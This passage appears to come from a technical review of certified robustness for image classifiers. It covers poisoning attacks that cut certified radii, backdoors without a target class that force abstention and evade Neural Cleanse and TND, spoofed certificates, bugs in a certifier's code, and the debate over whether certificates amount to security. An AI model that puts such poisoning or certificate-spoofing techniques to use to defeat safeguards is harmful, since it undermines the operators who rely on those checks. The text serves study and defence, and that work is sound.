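Their attack lowered the target class's average certified radius (ACR) by more than 30%. They tested it on MNIST and CIFAR-10 against training with Gaussian noise, MACER and SmoothAdv. They also report that poison made for one of these methods works against the others and against different network designs, so the attacker need not know exactly how the victim will train.

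A 30% fall in ACR does not mean that the system abstains on 30% more images, because the average depends heavily on images with nearly unanimous votes. If the share of votes for the right class falls from 99% to just under 95%, the radius shrinks by 30%, from 0.58 to 0.41 at σ = 0.25. A system that requires a radius of 0.25 still accepts the image, but one that requires 0.5 now abstains.

This attack affects clean images, unlike a backdoor, so an operator with trustworthy test data can detect it by measuring each class separately. An overall score may miss it, because with ten classes of equal size and similar radii, a 30% loss in one class lowers the average by only 3%.

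Any certificate issued after these poisoning attacks is still valid, because the proofs hold for whatever weights training produces. Radii shrink and certificates go missing because the certifier can prove less about a worse network. But operators install a certified model to get answers they can rely on, and the proofs don't limit how often the system will fail to give one.

### Defences against forced abstention

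Defences against ordinary backdoors mostly look for a trigger that sends images to one particular class. The backdoors of Lorenz and colleagues have no target class, and two of these defences, Neural Cleanse and TND, failed to detect them. The researchers also tried pruning, which removes the units least active on clean images. Removing three quarters of the units in the last hidden layer raised certification on triggered images from 15.6% to 38.0%, still far below the 90.8% on clean images.

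They recommend designing the fallback to handle the system's full workload, not just the occasional difficult input. This protects against any cause of abstention, but if the fallback is a team of people, it removes much of the saving from using a model. They also call for proofs that bound how often an attacker can force a system to abstain. Certification at 2ε provides such a bound for attackers who move each input by at most ε, but not for triggers outside that distance or for poisoned training data.

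*Robustness Certificates for Neural Networks* (2025) extends certification to the training data. It treats training as a system that changes step by step and uses a second neural network to bound the states that poisoned data could lead it to. If changes to the training or test data stay within a certified radius, the loss of test accuracy provably stays under a limit. This limit does not by itself limit abstentions, because a backdoored network can classify 98.6% of triggered images correctly and still have no certificates for them.

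## Whether certificates amount to security

Researchers who accept the same proofs can disagree about what a user may conclude from them. In a position paper presented in July 2025 at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference, Cullen and colleagues argue that certified robustness does not yet make a model secure. Mangal, Leino and colleagues had already defended certification against similar doubts in *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (2023). The position paper cites this defence only in passing, and nobody seems to have published a direct reply to the position paper.

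### Attacked inputs and useless classifiers

One of the sceptics' objections, which they call the paradox of detection without distinction, is that a certificate does not show whether an input is clean or attacked. The spoofed certificates described earlier support this. The 2023 paper's theorem on run-time checks, which concludes that an input that passes "is not an adversarial example", is also correct, but it assumes a change of at most ε, and nothing in the certifier enforces that limit.

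The theorem is also worded more strongly than its proof supports, because the check can succeed on an image that the model already misclassified before any attack. Brau and colleagues more carefully call a certified prediction stable rather than correct. They add that certifying correctness would require knowing the true class at run time, and that no current method comes close.

*MRCert* (2026), a defence against adversarial patches, tries to narrow this gap by certifying images that already carry a patch. It counts these certificates separately from those for clean images. The tests used patches of 16 and 32 pixels, so the method still relies on a size limit that an attacker may ignore.

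Cullen and colleagues also point to a classifier that returns the same class for every input. It is useless, yet it has a valid certificate of unlimited radius at every input. Measuring certified accuracy partly solves this problem, because such a classifier scores only 10% on ten equally common classes. But if 99% of the payments a bank screens are honest, a program that approves every payment has a certified accuracy of 99% at any radius and never catches a fraud. This is a good reason to report accuracy for each class alongside the certificates, but not an objection to certification itself.

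### Overconfidence and the choice of method

The sceptics expect the word "guaranteed" to make users overconfident. In their 2024 paper on certificate-aware attacks, Cullen and colleagues infer this from what non-experts are likely to assume, and they ran no experiment with users. The worry is plausible, partly because researchers now use the same vocabulary for quite different things:

- *Counterfactual Fragility Certificates* (2026) records how quickly a prediction loses support when a program weakens or removes groups of input features. It states plainly that this record is not a formal robustness certificate.
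- *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) uses an expensive certifier to calibrate a cheaper test. The guarantee limits how often the cheap test wrongly approves an input, averaged over all inputs. If the limit is 1%, every wrong approval could fall on one kind of image, and an attacker would look for that kind.

A buyer who reads only "certified" cannot tell which of these a product offers.

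The complaint that practitioners lack the information to choose a method has better support. Brau and colleagues decline to rank Lipschitz layers by performance because the best choice depends on memory, computation, architecture and target radius. They refer readers to a separate study that compares memory use, speed and certified accuracy, but it covers only this family of methods. Anyone choosing between families also has to convert between norms, which can shrink a radius to almost nothing, and compare scores that better tuning can change by several points.

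### Whether publishing certificates does harm

The most serious charge against certificates is that they can make a model less secure. The evidence is the 2024 attack, which used certified radii to find smaller adversarial changes. The paper on the attack calls the security certificates provide "illusory" if the attacker knows or can reconstruct them.

Publishing a certified model's radii appears to make it only slightly less secure than keeping them secret. On CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.5, using the certificates reduced the attackers' median successful change by only about a tenth, to 0.83. The researchers never attacked an undefended network, so their results don't show that a certified model with published radii is worse than no defence. A rough comparison suggests it is better. Brau and colleagues plot one CIFAR-10 image on which an ordinary network changes its answer at an ℓ2 distance of about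 0.07, less than a tenth of 0.83. That is a single image and a different network, but the difference is far larger than the advantage attackers gained from the certificates.

A system that checks radii at run time would also reject many of these attacks. In the CIFAR-10 experiment, a typical original image had a certified radius of about 0.53. Since certified regions for different classes cannot overlap, an attacked image at a distance of 0.83 can have a radius of at most about 0.30, and a system that requires a radius of 0.5 would abstain. Cullen and colleagues note that an adversarial example exactly on the boundary would have a radius of zero and would probably trigger an inspection.

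An attacker who wants a large spoofed radius therefore has to make a larger change. This is little obstacle on ImageNet, where Vo and colleagues spoofed certificates with changes that are small for photographs of that size. But the attacks with the smallest changes are not the ones with the largest certified radii, so evidence for one kind should not count as evidence for the other.

Cullen and colleagues also address the concern that publishing an attack could compromise deployed systems. They argue that ignoring a weakness provides no real security, and that earlier disclosures of data poisoning and backdoors led to defences.

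### The defence of certification

Mangal and colleagues concede at the outset that the practical impact of this research is unclear, that few organisations have adopted certified defences, and that companies deploy vulnerable models anyway. They also describe the usual threat model as too weak, because real attackers don't keep their changes within a norm bound, and too strong, because few attackers control every value of the input.

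Those who defend using norms to measure robustness argue mainly that resistance to tiny changes is a minimum requirement. An attacker who can rotate an image, repaint it or alter every pixel slightly can defeat a model that fails on slight alterations. This reasoning shows that the resistance is necessary against such an attacker, but not that it is enough for security. It also doesn't apply to an attacker who can only add a sticker and cannot change the other pixels.

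The alternative would be to certify against every change that preserves an image's meaning, but nobody can formally define that set. A second network could judge whether two images have the same meaning, but an attacker could then fool both networks at once. Norms also help with some other threats, since certificates for rotations use similar methods to bound the angle.

Mangal and colleagues also give a reason to want robust models that doesn't depend on attackers. They imagine a model that labels a cat as a dog because there is a tennis ball in the picture. Tennis balls often appear with dogs, but no person would use one to tell the two animals apart. They regard adversarial examples as the same kind of fault, since a meaningless pattern affects the answer. However, a certificate doesn't show that a model uses sensible features. The digit classifiers that ignored real changes of class had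 very large certified radii.

### What certified accuracy promises

The 2023 paper's most useful contribution to the dispute is an exact statement of what certified accuracy promises for a model as a whole. Let V be the certified accuracy at radius ε over all the natural inputs that the model will face. No attacker limited to ε can then push the model's accuracy below V, provided that two assumptions hold:

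1. Natural inputs with different true classes are at least 2ε apart.
2. The true class does not change anywhere within ε of a natural input.

The claim holds because a model that is correct and certified at an input gives the same answer wherever the attacker can move that input. The true class also stays the same, by the second assumption, so the answer remains correct. Such inputs make up a share V of the total.

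Experiments on MNIST by Tramèr and colleagues showed that the second assumption can fail. Under their attack at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.3, a network with a certified accuracy of 94% can match people's labels on at most about 85% of images, although the theorem would guarantee at least 94% if the assumption held. The assumption is safer for photographs, because their certified radii are much smaller than the changes needed to replace an object.

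The theorem also applies only to natural inputs of the kind the test set represents. De Palma warns that high certified accuracy does not generally guarantee robustness to the same changes once the inputs have shifted strongly, for example after a camera is replaced.

### Proofs and testing

Mangal and colleagues argue that certification ends the cycle of attack and defence, because new attacks cannot reduce certified accuracy. This is mathematically correct within the stated norm and radius.

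Attackers can still exploit faults in the certifier's code. Brau and colleagues describe work by Tobler and others, who found such faults in the reference implementation of GloRo, a Lipschitz method developed by three of the 2023 paper's authors. In one demonstration, the certifier declared a model robust on 98.42% of MNIST test images at a radius of 1.58, although adversarial examples existed within that radius for an even larger share of the images.

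Testing is still useful for certified models, because a successful attack inside the certified region can expose a fault in the proof, the program or the settings. *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* (2025) also treats testing as crucial alongside formal guarantees, although testing cannot itself provide a guarantee.

Mangal and colleagues also deny that accuracy and certified robustness must conflict. If classes are far enough apart, some function is accurate, robust and easy to certify with a Lipschitz bound. They admit that this function may be hard to learn and may need a larger network. Hu and colleagues, two of whom worked on the 2023 paper, have since built larger Lipschitz networks. These networks support the prediction that such methods would keep improving, but their certified accuracy on ImageNet is still low at an ℓ2 radius of 1.

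### Proposals for reporting

Mangal and colleagues want researchers to make clear whether "certification" means training a network to be easier to certify, measuring its certified accuracy before release, or checking each input after release. Only checking each input gives a user information about a particular answer.

Researchers measure certified accuracy on a sample, and standard inequalities bound the error. By Hoeffding's inequality, a random sample of 10,000 images gives a figure within 1.4 percentage points of the true value with 95% confidence, and a sample of 500 gives one within 6.1 points. These margins assume that nobody used the images to choose the settings, and they apply to a single trained network. Le and Cao found that networks with above-average certified robustness on one test set may lose their lead on another. They ask for confidence intervals and tests on new data.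 Sun and colleagues want researchers to report the distribution of vote shares instead of the average certified radius.

The sceptics look to shared infrastructure modelled on OpenDP, an open-source project for differential-privacy software, and VNN-COMP, an annual competition between neural-network verifiers. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* shows that the competition is still running. *SoK: Formal Methods for Fact-Checking and Information Integrity* (2026) credits the competition and its common file format with making certified robustness a reproducible engineering claim. The results aren't enough for a buyer to choose a complete defence, however, because the competition leaves out the training method, the fallback and the attackers that the buyer expects.

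The two groups disagree most directly about whether to publish radii. Mangal and colleagues describe systems that attach a certificate to each prediction, while Cullen and colleagues advise releasing only the class. An operator can partly satisfy both by checking the radius internally and using it only to decide whether to answer. An attacker can still tell from abstentions whether the radius passed the threshold, and with many queries could map where the check fails.

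*Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026) is a good example of how to word a certificate's limits. It certifies a bound on the attacks that a language-model filter misses. It states that a change in the mix of attacks, the users or the judging model can invalidate the certificate, and that the bound does not cover attackers who adapt to the filter.

### What a claim should state

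These proposals and the failures described in earlier sections suggest that a claim of provable robustness should state the following:

- The version of the model, including any preprocessing, and the version of the certifier.
- The norm, the radius and the pixel scale. A radius of 0.5 is 255 times smaller if pixel values run from 0 to 255 instead of from 0 to 1.
- The noise level, the number of votes and the failure probability. At α = 0.001, a million certified inputs could include about 1,000 false certificates. If an attacker can submit one image 1,000 times with fresh noise, the chance of at least one false certificate could be as high as 63%.
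- The arithmetic that the proof assumes and the arithmetic that the running system uses.
- The source of the random numbers, and whether the operator reuses noise or keeps the seed secret.
- The ordinary and certified accuracy, the number of test images, and how much tuning and how many training runs lie behind the figures.
- The rule for abstaining, the fallback, and how far an attacker can raise the abstention rate.
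- Who can see the radii and vote shares.

Suppose a company advertises a "provably robust image classifier". The accuracy figures below are those of the CIFAR-10 classifier that Sun and colleagues trained with noise of σ = 0.5, and the other details are invented. A full version of the claim might read:

> Version 3 of this classifier sorts small photographs into ten classes by a vote over 100,000 noisy copies (Gaussian noise, σ = 0.5, pixel values from 0 to 1). On 10,000 test images not used for tuning, the vote gave the right class for 68.7%. For 45.7%, the vote was right and we could certify that no change of ℓ2 length up to 0.5 alters the majority. Each certificate has at most a 0.001 chance of being false. The network runs in float32, which the proof permits, and we draw fresh noise for every image with a sound sampling method and a secret seed. We trained one network with published settings,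 and another training run could score differently. The system answers only if the certified radius is at least 0.5 and otherwise passes the image to a person. Under attacks of up to 0.5, we can promise a correct automatic answer for only 23.7% of images. Users see the class but not the radius. The certificate does not show that the class is correct, and it does not cover larger changes, most rotations and stickers, or tampering with the training data.

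The longer wording also makes clear in advance what would prove the company wrong. The claim would be false if testers repeatedly found changes of length 0.4 that altered the majority vote for certified images, and confirmed them with fresh votes. A misclassified photograph of a rotated car would not refute it, although a customer told only that the classifier was provably robust might reasonably think it did.
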